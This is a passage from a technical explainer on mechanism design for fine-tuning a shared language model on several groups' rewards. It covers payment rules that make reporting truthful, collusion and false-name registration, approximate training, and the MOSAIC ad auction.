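A developer who wants some protection for the worst-off group can also fall back on random dictatorship, which needs no payments. Under maximum normalisation, each of the n groups values its favourite response at 1, and random dictatorship selects that response with probability at least 1/n, so every group gets an expected value of at least 1/n. The best max-min value is at most 1, so random dictatorship guarantees at least 1/n of it.

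### Rules that ignore how much a group cares

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' valuations instead of adding them, so the rule picks the model that maximises

v(π; r₁) × v(π; r₂) × … × v(π; rₙ)

Nash welfare, the product of the groups' rewards, is zero for a model that leaves any group with nothing, and a given gain raises it more if it goes to a group that has little. Doubling all of one group's rewards doubles the product for every model, so it doesn't change which model is best. Many people regard this as an advantage, because the developer doesn't have to compare one group's rewards with another's, but it's a serious handicap for payments.

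Suppose groups report what responses are worth to them in money, with no normalisation, so that a group may care very little about the outcome. Take any rule that ignores the scale of a group's rewards, and hold the other groups' reports fixed. Let r and r′ be two reports that lead to models π and π′ at prices p and p′. For any positive number c, a group with rewards c·r gets the same model π as a group with rewards r. By the price-list argument it must also pay the same price p. Such a group is honest only if

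c·v(π; r) − p ≥ c·v(π′; r) − p′

or, rearranged,

p − p′ ≤ c·(v(π; r) − v(π′; r))

This must hold for every c, and the right-hand side approaches zero as c does, so p can't be higher than p′. Swapping the two reports shows that p′ can't be higher than p. So all reports have the same price, and payments create no incentive. A rule that ignores scale is therefore implementable only if groups would be honest without payments.

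The price of lying must be high enough to deter a group that cares a great deal. But a group that cares almost nothing gets the same model at the same price, and it would rather lie than pay.

Without payments, a group can gain by misreporting under Nash welfare. In the running example, group 2 reports (0, 1) and group 1's true rewards are (1, 0.4). If the model produces A with probability q, the product of the groups' expected rewards is (0.4 + 0.6q)(1 − q). Its derivative is 0.2 − 1.2q, so if group 1 reports truthfully, q = 1/6 and group 1 gets 0.5. If group 1 reports (1, 0) instead, the product becomes q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2, and group 1's true expected reward rises to 0.7. So with unrestricted scales, no payments can implement Nash welfare.

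### Nash welfare with normalised rewards

Maximum normalisation rules out arbitrarily small rewards, so the scale argument no longer applies to the plain product. With two responses, Nash welfare is then implementable for groups of known size. If group 2 reports (0, 1) and group 1 reports (1, 1 − s), the model produces A with probability 1 − 1/(2s) when s is at least 1/2, and never produces A when s is smaller. The probability rises with s, and Myerson's formula gives a payment of ½ log(2s) when s is at least 1/2. If group 1's true rewards are (1, 0.4), it pays 0.091 for reporting them truthfully and 0.347 for reporting (1, 0), and exaggerating lowers its utility from 0.409 to 0.353.

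Three responses are again enough to break the rule. Let group 2 report (0, 1, 0.5), as in the max-min example, and compare two reports by group 1:

| Group 1's rewards | Probability of B | Probability of C | Value of own model | Value of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0.6) | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.471 |
| (1, 0.3, 1) | 3/14 | 11/14 | 0.850 | 1.000 |

The first kind of group gains 0.129 by being honest and the second loses 0.150, so the cycle sums to −0.021. A group with rewards (1, 0.3, 1) cares more about getting C instead of B, but it also gets some reward from B. Because Nash welfare gives less weight to groups that are already well off, this group gets less of what it wants.

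Park and colleagues mention a variant, Nash's bargaining solution, which first subtracts each group's lowest reward from all of its rewards. The outcome then no longer depends on how strongly a group cares. Mixing a group's reward vector with a vector of ones weakens its preferences by bringing all its rewards closer to 1. The mixed vector still satisfies maximum normalisation, and the bargaining solution is unchanged. A group's preferences can therefore be arbitrarily weak even under maximum normalisation, so the scale argument applies in full.

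With three responses, A, B and C, a group can gain by misreporting its rewards under the bargaining solution without payments. Suppose group 2 reports (0, 1, 0.8) and group 1's true rewards are (1, 0, 0.6). If group 1 reports honestly, the model always produces C, which gives group 1 a reward of 0.6. If group 1 instead reports (1, 0, 0.3), the model produces A with probability 2/7 and C with probability 5/7, which gives group 1 an expected reward of 0.714. The bargaining solution is therefore not implementable.

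### Rules that use only rankings

The same reasoning applies to every rule that depends only on how groups rank the responses. The Borda count is one such rule. With four responses, each group gives three points to its favourite, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last, and the model always produces the response with the most points.

Suppose groups 2 and 3 both rank the responses B, A, C, D, and group 1 ranks them A, B, C, D. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If group 1 claims to rank B last, by reporting A, C, D, B, then B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7.

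A charge can't prevent this lie without giving another group a reason to lie. A group with rewards (1, 0.02, 0.01, 0) gains 0.98 by lying in this way, so the developer would have to charge at least 0.98 more for the report A, C, D, B than for the report A, B, C, D. But a group with rewards (1, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98) really does rank the responses A, C, D, B. It would lose only 0.03 by reporting A, B, C, D instead, because it likes B nearly as much as A, so it would lie to avoid the charge. Under the Borda count, the developer can't distinguish a group that would hate B from one that would barely mind it if both rank the responses in the same order.

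Both vectors satisfy maximum normalisation, so normalising rewards doesn't help. A ranking-based rule is implementable only if it is already truthful without payments, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, few rules other than dictatorship are. Payments can make more rules truthful only if those rules depend on how strongly groups hold their preferences.

### Exponential averages of rewards

Park and colleagues study a family of rules that lies between the average and the worst case. For N groups, the aggregated reward of response x is

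R(x) = (1/α) log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(α rᵢ(x)) )

with the ordinary average when α = 0. As α goes to minus infinity, R(x) approaches the lowest reward that any group gives to x, and as α goes to infinity, the highest. Park and colleagues derive this family from six conditions on fair aggregation. One of them is that adding the same amount to every reward shouldn't change any comparison. Another, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, which the formula does only if α is negative.

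Even for very negative α, this formula differs from the max-min rule. It compares the groups' rewards one response at a time, while max-min compares their average rewards over all the model's responses. Suppose two groups have rewards (1, 0, 0.3) and (0, 1, 0.3) for responses A, B and C. The lowest rewards for the three responses are then 0, 0 and 0.3. A developer who trains on those, with no penalty, gets a model that always produces C and gives each group 0.3. Under the max-min rule, the model would produce A and B equally often and give each group an average of 0.5.

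Suppose the developer trains on R with a KL penalty, so that π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) exp(R(x)/λ). If group i raises its reward for x by a small amount, R(x) rises by a fraction of that amount, namely

gᵢ(x) = exp(α rᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(α rⱼ(x))

Here gᵢ(x) is group i's share of influence over response x. If the group raises its reward for x, the probability of any other response y changes by −π(x)π(y)gᵢ(x)/λ per unit of reward. If it raises its reward for y instead, the probability of x changes by −π(x)π(y)gᵢ(y)/λ. Symmetry requires these two changes to be equal, so a group must have the same share of influence over every response.

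With at least two groups and freely varying rewards, only α = 0 guarantees this, since each group's share is then always 1/N. For any other α, the share depends on the rewards. Take α = −1, and let two groups have rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1) for A, B and C. Group 1's share is 0.27 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.73 for C, so it has the least influence over the response it likes best. With λ = 1 and equal initial probabilities for the three responses, a small increase in group 1's reward for A lowers the probability of B by 0.031 per unit, while a small increase in its reward for B lowers the probability of A by 0.058 per unit. Because these two effects differ, no payments can make this rule truthful.

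Maximum normalisation doesn't make these rules implementable when there are three or more responses, because a group can keep one reward at 1 and still vary two others independently. With two responses, A and B, a group's normalised preferences lie on a single scale. The probability of A then rises with a group's preference for A for every α, and payments can make the rule truthful if the group sizes are known.

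### Pooling opinions instead of rewards

Park and colleagues nonetheless prove that payments can make a rule of this form truthful for every α. They assume a different kind of preference, so their result doesn't contradict the symmetry test.

In the pooling scheme described earlier, the pooled probability of answer a is proportional to (Σᵢ Pᵢ(a)^α)^(1/α), and each labeler wants the result to be close to their own opinion. Park and colleagues measure the distance between an opinion P and a pooled opinion Q by

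d(P, Q) = (sgn(α)/(1 − α)) · (1 − Σₐ P(a)^α Q(a)^(1−α))

where sgn(α) is 1 for positive α and −1 for negative α. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence of Q from P.

The next step is to ask which pooled opinion Q has the smallest total distance from all the reported opinions. The total is convex in Q, so the answer is the point where moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no improvement. At that point, the sum

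Σᵢ (Pᵢ(a)/Q(a))^α

has the same value for every answer a. Solving for Q(a) gives exactly the pooling formula. So pooling, which looked like an arbitrary compromise, maximises the labelers' total welfare if welfare means closeness to one's own opinion.

Once a rule maximises a sum of valuations, VCG payments apply. Labeler i pays the amount by which their report raises the others' total distance from the pooled opinion:

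cᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ d(Pⱼ, Q) − min over Q′ of Σⱼ≠ᵢ d(Pⱼ, Q′)

Honesty is then each labeler's best choice, for the same reason as with the affine payment.

For α = 1, pooling takes the ordinary average. Suppose one labeler's opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and the other's is (0.2, 0.8), so the pooled opinion is (0.4, 0.6). Without payments, labeler 1 could report (1, 0) and move the average to exactly (0.6, 0.4). The payments remove the temptation:

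| Labeler 1 reports | Pooled opinion | Distance from labeler 1's opinion | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), the truth | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.081 | 0.092 | −0.173 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.335 | −0.335 |

Park and colleagues also include α = 0, where pooling takes the geometric mean of the opinions, and they say that the matching distance is the KL divergence. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the result depends on its direction. The geometric mean minimises the total divergence from the pooled opinion to the labelers' opinions, while the ordinary average minimises the total in the other direction.

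### What the positive result assumes

The same function of the reports can be implementable for one kind of preference and not for another. Suppose each labeler's opinion comes from rewards as in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists, with Pᵢ(a) proportional to exp(rᵢ(a)). Park and colleagues show that pooling the opinions then gives the same result as aggregating the rewards exponentially, provided the constants of proportionality are equal across labelers. Training with a KL penalty also produces the pooled opinion if λ = 1 and the initial model is uniform.

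Payments can make these rules truthful if labelers want the outcome to match their opinion, but generally can't if labelers want a high average reward. Under Park and colleagues' assumption, a labeler with the opinion (0.6, 0.4) is happiest when the model gives the second answer 40 per cent of the time. A labeler who values a model at its average reward, and likes the first answer even slightly better, would want the first answer every time. Park and colleagues remark that their results have an analogue for reward aggregation, but this is true only if people judge the outcome by the same distance, not if they value models as Sun and colleagues assume.

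The scheme also assumes that distance is worth the same amount of money to every labeler, because an opinion doesn't reveal how much its owner cares. Suppose distance matters five times as much to labeler 1 in the example as the developer thinks. An honest report then gives a utility of −0.497. Reporting (0.867, 0.133) moves the pooled opinion to (0.533, 0.467) and raises the utility to −0.280, even after a payment of 0.235. If labelers could care arbitrarily little, the scale argument would apply here as well, and no payments could make pooling truthful. Park and colleagues avoid that conclusion only by assuming that the developer knows the scale in advance.

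The utility in their model also depends on the pooled opinion, not on the language model that results from it. Their training algorithm draws a preferred answer from the pooled opinion and adjusts the language model towards it, starting from an earlier version. A labeler who cares about the finished model's output may still have a reason to misreport. Their experiments train models to summarise Reddit posts and include no lying labelers or payments.

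Park and colleagues suggest two ways to collect the charges. A government agency could impose them as a tax if it required everyone to share one model, or a company could adjust what it pays its labelers. The second seems more practical, since labelers already receive wages. The company could pay everyone a fixed amount large enough to cover the likely charges and deduct cᵢ from it. This wouldn't weaken the incentive to be honest, because cᵢ doesn't depend on the wage.

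## How much choice is left in setting the payments?

A developer with payments that make a training rule truthful can add to group i's bill any amount that depends only on the other groups' reports and the initial model. Like a labeler's fixed wage, this amount doesn't affect incentives. Payment equivalence means that this is the only freedom the developer has. If p and p′ both make the rule truthful, then

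p′ᵢ = pᵢ + gᵢ

where group i's own report can't change gᵢ. This term is a fee if it is positive and a rebate if it is negative. If payment equivalence fails, the developer can also change how much more one report costs than another.

### Why gaps between reports leave room

In the running example with three possible reports, the price of (1, 0.4) could be anything from 0 to 0.079 if (1, 1) was free. This freedom came from the gap between the two reports. As before, let s be the group's reward for A minus its reward for B, and suppose two neighbouring intensities, s and s + h, lead to A with probabilities q and q′. For honest reporting, the second report must cost between s(q′ − q) and (s + h)(q′ − q) more than the first, which is a range of width h(q′ − q).

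Between s = 0 and s = 0.6, the probability of A rises by 0.132. If the possible intensities are evenly spaced, h apart, the range of possible prices has a total width of 0.132h. This is 0.079 with one step, 0.040 with two and 0.013 with six. If every intensity is possible, the range shrinks to the single price given by Myerson's formula, 0.041.

The model doesn't have to change smoothly for this to work, since a probability can't rise by more than 1 in total. For example, the earlier rule produces A if group 1 reports an intensity of at least 0.7. If every intensity is possible, group 1 must pay exactly 0.7 more for A than for B, but if intensities only come in steps of 0.1, any difference from 0.6 to 0.7 works.

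The same argument extends to more responses through the convex function G, whose slopes are the model's probabilities. The training rule determines these probabilities, so along a straight line of permitted reports, honest utility must change by the same amount under every truthful payment rule. G may have kinks along the line, but too few to affect the total change. Under summation normalisation, the line between any two reward vectors stays in the domain. Under maximum normalisation, it may leave the domain, but two straight segments through the vector of ones connect the same reward vectors and stay inside, because mixing a reward vector with ones keeps its highest reward at 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that every implementable rule satisfies payment equivalence if each group has one member and the developer knows this.

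*Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2009) gives the exact condition for payments to be unique, apart from gᵢ, for any set of outcomes, finite or infinite. The shortest path from any report to any other and the shortest path back must have lengths that add up to zero. The upper and lower limits on the price difference are then equal. With the three reports above, the shortest path from (1, 1) to (1, 0.4) has length 0.079 and the shortest path back has length 0, so the condition fails. *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets* (2014) extends the condition to bidders with private spending limits.

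### Whole-number group sizes

Group sizes also leave some choice in the payments, because they are whole numbers. Suppose the developer knows that group 1's rewards are (1, 0.4) but not whether it has one member or two. Let Δ be the increase in the model's value to each member when the group reports two members instead of one. A one-member group would gain Δ by inventing a second member, so reporting two must cost at least Δ more than reporting one. A two-member group would lose 2Δ by hiding a member, so the extra charge can't exceed 2Δ. Any extra charge from Δ to 2Δ gives neither group a reason to misreport its size.

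If group 2 reports (0, 1), the probability of A rises from 0.401 to 0.550 when group 1 reports a second member, and the gain per member, Δ, is 0.089. The extra charge for the second member can therefore be anything from 0.089 to 0.178. The affine payments are 0.041 for one member and 0.175 for two, a difference of 0.134, but the developer could charge the two-member group 0.04 more and groups of either size would still report truthfully. The range is proportionally narrower for larger groups, because going from k members to k + 1 must cost between k and k + 1 times the gain per member.

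Sun and colleagues show that payments become unique again if the group might also be indifferent between all responses. An indifferent group has no effect on an SW-Max model, however many members it has, so by the price-list argument it must pay the same at every size. To compare any two reports, one can therefore move in small steps from the first reward vector to indifference, change the size there, and move in small steps to the second reward vector. Changing the size doesn't change the payment, and if the model responds continuously to reports, the freedom in setting the payment changes over the other steps shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller.

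Their theorem covers any continuous, implementable rule for which some reward vector leads to the same model at every size. Under maximum normalisation, that vector must be all ones. SW-Max rules with a KL or χ² penalty qualify. In the example, the extra charge for a second member must then be exactly 0.134.

Continuity is unnecessary if groups may have any normalised rewards. Suppose the largest permitted size is two. Two members with rewards (1, 0.7) have a combined vector of (2, 1.4), which exceeds (1, 0.4) by 1 for both responses, so they rank models and prices as one member with rewards (1, 0.4) does. Neither group may prefer the other's model and price to its own, so their honest utilities must differ by exactly 1. Every smaller group can be matched in this way to a group of the largest size. The argument for a single known size determines the largest groups' utilities up to a constant,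 and the matching then determines all the others up to the same constant. Payment equivalence therefore also holds for a total-variation penalty, under which the model can jump. The developer gains extra freedom from varying group sizes only if it can rule out some rewards in advance.

Such knowledge can be worth money. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example in which an auctioneer knows that bidder 1 wants either item A or item B, but not both, and values the one it wants at $4 or more. Bidder 1 bids $5 for A, bidder 2 bids $3 for B and bidder 3 bids $1 for A. The VCG mechanism charges bidder 1 only $1. A flat price of $4 for whichever item bidder 1 wants also gives it no reason to lie, because it has no use for the other item, and the items still go to the bidders who value them most. *Socially efficient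 mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) uses shortest paths to find the best such payments for the organiser when each participant has a finite list of possible preferences.

### How large the fee can be

When payment equivalence holds, every truthful payment for an SW-Max rule is the affine payment plus gᵢ. An indifferent group's affine payment is zero, so it pays gᵢ. If payments can't be negative, neither can gᵢ. As Sun and colleagues point out, the affine payment is therefore the lowest truthful payment that never requires the developer to pay a group.

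Individual rationality caps the fee gᵢ. Because gᵢ can't depend on group i's report, it can't exceed the lowest utility that group i could get by reporting honestly under the affine payment. In the running example, where group 2 reports (0, 1), group 1's lowest utility is 0.380, which occurs when it has one member with rewards (1, 0). The developer could therefore charge group 1, whose actual rewards are (1, 0.4), anything from 0.041 to 0.421. The same calculation gives a range of 0.123 to 0.599 for group 2, so the developer can collect between 0.164 and 1.020 in total.

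Prasad and colleagues call the mechanism with the highest payments in this range the weakest-type mechanism and credit it to Krishna and Perry. In their setting, with finitely many outcomes and connected domains, no other truthful and individually rational payments are higher for any set of reports.

Sun and colleagues also show that the range can be very narrow. Suppose the initial model produces A with a tiny probability ε, group i has a single member who wants only A, and every other group wants only B. Training won't raise the probability of A, so the trained model is worth at most ε to group i, and the fee can't exceed ε. Payments that are truthful, non-negative and individually rational must therefore be close to the affine payment for some reports and initial models, though not for all, as the running example shows.

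The conclusion is stronger if a group can stay out and use the other groups' model for free. An indifferent group then gains nothing by joining, so it would stay out if charged any fee. If payments also can't be negative, only the affine payment remains.

### Why the bills don't match the cost of training

Customers train a model together to share its cost, but their affine payments depend on how much they disagree and on the penalty, not on the computing bill. Two one-member groups with the same rewards, (1, 0), agree completely, but with λ = 1 and an even initial split, each pays 0.067 because it moves the model further from its initial state. These payments approach zero as λ does.

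Economists say a mechanism has budget balance when the bills always add up to the cost. If the mechanism maximises total value, the developer generally can't achieve this by choosing the terms gᵢ. Green and Laffont (1977) showed that, if people may attach any values to public projects, the only truthful mechanisms that maximise total value are Groves mechanisms. These are the VCG mechanism with a term added to each person's bill that their own report can't change. Holmström (1979) extended this result to connected domains. Green and Laffont also showed that, with unrestricted values, no choice of these terms balances the budget for every set of reports.

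The same problem arises with normalised rewards and a KL penalty. The table shows the affine payments for two one-member groups, again with λ = 1 and an even initial split.

| Group 1 reports | Group 2 reports | Group 1 pays | Group 2 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.240 |

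Each group's fee can depend only on the other group's report, so the fees add the same amount to the top and bottom rows combined as to the two middle rows combined. If the bills had the same total in every row, these two pairs of rows would have equal sums. But the affine payments sum to 0.240 for one pair and 0.222 for the other, and no fees or rebates can remove the difference.

The developer can still add fixed fees that cover the cost, but it will then sometimes collect more than it needs. Individual rationality may also prevent it from collecting enough. The model in the running example is worth 1.239 to the two groups together, but the developer can't charge them more than 1.020 in total, so it would make a loss if its costs were 1.1.

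Both groups may even end up worse off than with the initial model. That model, with its even split, is worth 0.7 to group 1 and 0.5 to group 2. After honest reports, training and affine payments, their utilities are 0.600 and 0.476. Training raises the total value by only 0.039, while the developer collects 0.164 in payments. Individual rationality doesn't rule this out, because it only requires an honest group's utility to be at least zero, not at least what the group would get from the initial model.

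### When rewards can be negative

Zero is a natural benchmark for a customer that gets no model unless it joins. It fits less well in the advertising auction of Soumalias and colleagues, where the user gets one reply whether or not a particular advertiser takes part. An advertiser's reward can also be negative when its own language model is less likely to give the reply than the platform's reference model, because the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

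Because these rewards can be arbitrarily negative, no finite subsidy guarantees every honest advertiser a utility of at least zero. If the subsidy grew with an advertiser's reported losses, the advertiser would have a reason to exaggerate them. Soumalias and colleagues therefore choose the fixed term so that an advertiser with zero reward for every candidate reply has a utility of exactly zero. An honest advertiser with no negative rewards then never expects a loss, a property they call "almost" individual rationality.

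This choice also affects who joins. Without it, every honest advertiser would have the same expected utility, so a company selling internet privacy software could gain as much as a music school from a question about learning an instrument. In tests, the choice raised the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its utility from 0.4 to 0.8.

An advertiser that expects a loss may still want to take part, because joining is never worse than staying out when the list of candidates is fixed. Group 2 preferred to join for the same reason when its rewards were (−1, 0). Soumalias and colleagues' impossibility argument therefore applies when the benchmark is zero, but not when an advertiser that stays out would have to accept the reply its rivals produced.

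### Groups that act together

DSIC guarantees only that no group can gain by misreporting alone. In the running example, both groups can gain by agreeing to claim that they are indifferent. The model then stays at its even split and nobody pays, which both groups prefer to the outcome of honest reporting. But either group would do better by breaking the agreement. If group 2 claims to be indifferent, group 1 gets 0.744 by reporting honestly and 0.700 by keeping to the agreement.

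Other agreements need less trust. Suppose there is no penalty, groups 1 and 2 have one member each and want only A, and group 3 has three members who want only B. Honest reports give B the higher total, 3 to 2. If groups 1 and 2 both claim four members, A wins by 8 to 3. A would still win by 4 to 3 if either group were removed, so neither changes the outcome alone. Each therefore pays nothing and could not gain by going back on the deal.

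Green and Laffont (1979) studied coalitions of this kind in decisions about public projects. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) describes the same weakness in auctions of several items, where bidders who would lose if they bid honestly can raise their bids together and win at low prices.

### One group posing as several

A single group can get the same advantage by registering under several names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) called this false-name bidding and showed that it can be profitable in VCG auctions of several items. Affine payments are vulnerable to it as well. In the running example, suppose group 1's only member registers repeatedly, each time as a separate one-member group with its true rewards of (1, 0.4), while group 2 honestly reports (0, 1):

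| Names used by group 1 | Probability of A | Value to its one member | Total payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.641 | 0.041 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.730 | 0.090 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.928 | 0.110 | 0.819 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.015 | 0.981 |

If the member instead claimed to be a group of two under one name, it would get the same model as with two names, but it would pay 0.175 and its utility would fall to 0.555. The affine payment charges each name only for the change that name makes. With ten names, each makes almost no difference because the other nine have already changed the model.

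A group can benefit from registering its members separately, even if it invents none. Three people with rewards (1, 0.4) pay 0.384 as one group but 0.123 in total if they register separately, and the model is the same. This happens because the affine payment grows roughly with the square of a group's size.

The developer could use the remaining freedom in the payments to charge a fixed fee for each registration. A fee of 0.06 would stop the one-member group in the table from using extra names. It wouldn't stop the group of three from splitting, which saves 0.261 and would cost only 0.12 in extra fees. A higher fee would deter larger groups from splitting, but it might drive away honest small ones. A developer that signs contracts with the hospitals of one city can check who its customers are much more easily than a platform that lets anyone open an account.

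## Do the payments survive approximate training and noisy rewards?

The proof that affine payments make groups honest assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the developer's objective. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, at a model that is at best close to the maximum. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) found that when an organiser keeps the VCG payment formula but replaces exact maximisation with a faster, imperfect algorithm, the mechanism almost always stops being truthful.

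### Why groups lie to an imperfect algorithm

Under VCG payments, a participant's utility is the total value of the outcome, calculated with its own true values and the others' reported ones, plus a term that its report can't change. Each participant therefore wants the algorithm to maximize this total. If the algorithm finds the maximum from honest reports, no participant can gain by lying, but if it falls short, a false report may lead it to a better outcome. Nisan and Ronen show that the same is true of affine payments.

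The simplest example is an auction whose algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid just below Alice, and so on, so no bid is best regardless of what the others do.

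The same thing can happen in the running example, where group 1 has rewards (1, 0.4) and group 2 has (0, 1). Suppose training stops halfway, so that the log-odds of A against B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) move only half as far from the even split as they should. After honest reports, the model produces A with probability 0.450 instead of 0.401, and the objective reaches 1.215 instead of 1.220. Group 1 can correct this by reporting (1, 0.8), which understates its preference for A. This report doubles the gap between the total rewards, so half-finished training ends at exactly the right model, and group 1's utility rises by 0.005. If group 2 were indifferent, group 1's best lie would be to claim two members instead of one. The best report now depends on what the other group reports, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

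A group can gain at most the amount by which training falls short of the objective's maximum when the group is honest. This is because no lie can raise the objective, calculated with the group's true rewards, above that maximum. The limit is weaker when many groups share a model, because the objective adds up everyone's value. If a hundred groups each value the model at about 1, a training run that falls one per cent short could let a single group gain up to about 1 by lying, which is as much as the whole model is worth to it.

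Nisan and Ronen prove that VCG payments rarely make an imperfect algorithm truthful. In auctions of several items, they call an algorithm reasonable if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. With VCG payments, no reasonable algorithm is truthful unless it always finds the allocation with the highest total value. For a family of problems in which an organiser assigns tasks at the lowest total cost, they prove that any truthful algorithm that misses the optimum gives results arbitrarily far from it for some inputs.

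They also propose a "second chance" mechanism that makes use of the participants' interest in a better outcome. Along with its report, each participant can submit an appeal suggesting other inputs that the algorithm might try, without changing what the participant claims to want. A group that suspects a lie would improve training can then report honestly and ask the developer to test the lie. In fine-tuning, though, every appeal would require another training run.

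### Maximising exactly over a smaller set

In Nisan and Ronen's analysis, the organiser can essentially choose only which set of outcomes to consider, and must then maximise exactly over that set. A developer could draw up a list of models before seeing any reports, calculate the objective for each and pick the best. If the developer also uses this list to work out what would have happened without group i, the original proof applies unchanged.

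Choosing from the list gives a worse model than full training does. Suppose the list contains five models, which produce A with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the running example, the model with probability 0.5 is the best of these, and its objective is 0.020 lower than after full training. The gap can be much larger if every group wants something that no model on the list provides.

The list must not depend on the reports, so the developer cannot build it by training one model on each group's reported rewards and then adding merged versions. Suppose the developer in the running example does this, with a single merged model halfway between the two in log-odds. If group 1 is honest, the merged model produces A with probability 0.450. The rule picks it, and group 1's utility is 0.595. If group 1 reports (1, 0.6) instead, the merged model's probability of A falls to 0.426. The rule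 still picks the merged model, but group 1's utility rises to 0.599. Group 1 gains by lying because its report changes the models on the list, even though the developer chooses the best model from each list.

A safer version would merge models that the developer had already trained on general qualities such as brevity and formality, and use the groups' reports only to choose among the merged models.

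### Cheaper ways to work out the bills

Even if training is exact, the affine payment takes a lot of computation, because it compares the final model with the one the developer would have trained without group i. Sun and colleagues point out that n groups require n further training runs. They suggest two shortcuts, which both keep the final model but search for the best model without group i in a small set instead of among all models. The best model in a small set can't be better than the best overall, so no group pays more under either shortcut than under the exact payment.

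One shortcut uses the intermediate models that developers usually save during the main run. It needs no extra training, and no bill is negative, because the set of saved models includes the final one. But group i's report influences every saved model, so the group can change a term that the proof requires to be independent of its report. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that honesty is no longer guaranteed, though they expect this influence to be too complicated for groups to exploit in practice.

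In the running example, however, group 1 can exploit it with the most obvious lie. If group 1 is honest, training moves the probability of A steadily down from 0.5 to 0.401. Without group 1, the developer would have gone further in the same direction, to 0.269. Of the saved models, the final one is therefore best for the rest of the objective, and group 1 pays nothing. If group 1 reports (1, 0), the model never moves from the even split, so it again pays nothing. The lie gains the group 0.059, the same as it would without payments.

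The other shortcut trains a model without group i but stops early. Group i has no influence on this run, so honesty remains a dominant strategy as long as the main run is exact. The developer has to fix the stopping point without looking at group i's report, and so can't keep training until the bill turns positive. Bills can be negative, because the fully trained final model may serve the other groups better than the half-trained one does. Suppose the run without group 1 stops when the probability of A has fallen to 0.450:

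| How the developer calculates the bill | Bill if group 1 is honest | Bill for reporting (1, 0) | Group 1's gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact affine payment | 0.041 | 0.120 | −0.020 |
| Saved intermediate models | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |
| Early-stopped run without group 1 | −0.034 | 0.045 | −0.020 |
| Early-stopped run, negative bills raised to zero | 0 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

The last row shows why the developer has to pay out the negative bills. Raising them to zero narrows the difference between the two prices, which makes the lie profitable again.

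With the KL penalty, the developer can avoid the extra runs altogether. An honest group's utility is λ log(Z/Z₋ᵢ), where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(R(x)/λ) over all responses and Z₋ᵢ is the same sum without group i's rewards. Each term of Z₋ᵢ is the matching term of Z multiplied by exp(−wᵢrᵢ(x)/λ). Dividing by Z turns the terms of Z into the final model's probabilities, so the affine payment is

pᵢ = wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) + λ log Σₓ π(x) exp(−wᵢ rᵢ(x)/λ)

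This formula depends only on the final model and group i's own report. For group 1 it gives 0.641 + log 0.549 = 0.041, as before. A developer can estimate both terms by sampling responses from the final model, and in this example a thousand samples would estimate the payment to within about 0.001. The estimate becomes unreliable when a group is large compared with λ, because the second term then depends mostly on rare responses that the group dislikes. The formula equals the affine payment only if training reaches the exact optimum.

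### MOSAIC: choosing among sampled replies

The advertising auction of Soumalias and colleagues, which they call MOSAIC, avoids training a combined model. When a user sends a query, the auction works as follows:

1. A generating model π_gen produces M candidate replies, y₁ to y_M.
2. Advertisers report their rewards for each candidate, and the platform adds these up to get a total R(yⱼ).
3. The platform returns one candidate at random. The probability qⱼ of returning yⱼ is proportional to bⱼ exp(R(yⱼ)/λ), where bⱼ = π₀(yⱼ)/π_gen(yⱼ) and π₀ is the platform's ordinary model.

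The factor bⱼ corrects for the choice of generating model. If π_gen produces a reply five times as often as π₀ does, that reply appears on the list five times too often, so bⱼ divides its weight by five. As M grows, the probability of each reply approaches π₀(y) exp(R(y)/λ), scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the distribution that exact fine-tuning with the KL penalty would produce.

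For example, suppose π₀ mentions a brand in 10 per cent of its replies and π_gen mentions it in 50 per cent. A reply with the brand then has b = 0.2, and a reply without it has b = 1.8. The only advertiser has a reward of 2 for a mention and 0 otherwise, and λ = 1. If the list contains one reply of each kind, the brand appears with probability 0.2e²/(0.2e² + 1.8) = 0.451, which is also the ideal probability. If the platform had drawn two candidates from π₀ instead, there would have been an 81 per cent chance that neither mentioned the brand, and the advertiser could not then have got a mention however much it offered to pay.

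### Why honesty is optimal for any number of candidates

For a fixed list of candidates, the probabilities qⱼ are exactly those that maximise

Σⱼ qⱼ R(yⱼ) − λ Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ/b̄ⱼ)

where b̄ⱼ is bⱼ divided by the sum of all the b's. This is an SW-Max objective with a KL penalty. The candidates take the place of the full set of responses, and b̄ takes the place of the initial model. The solution therefore has the same form as before, with qⱼ proportional to b̄ⱼ exp(R(yⱼ)/λ). MOSAIC thus maximises exactly over a small set, as the theory of Nisan and Ronen requires. A short list makes the reply worse but doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest.

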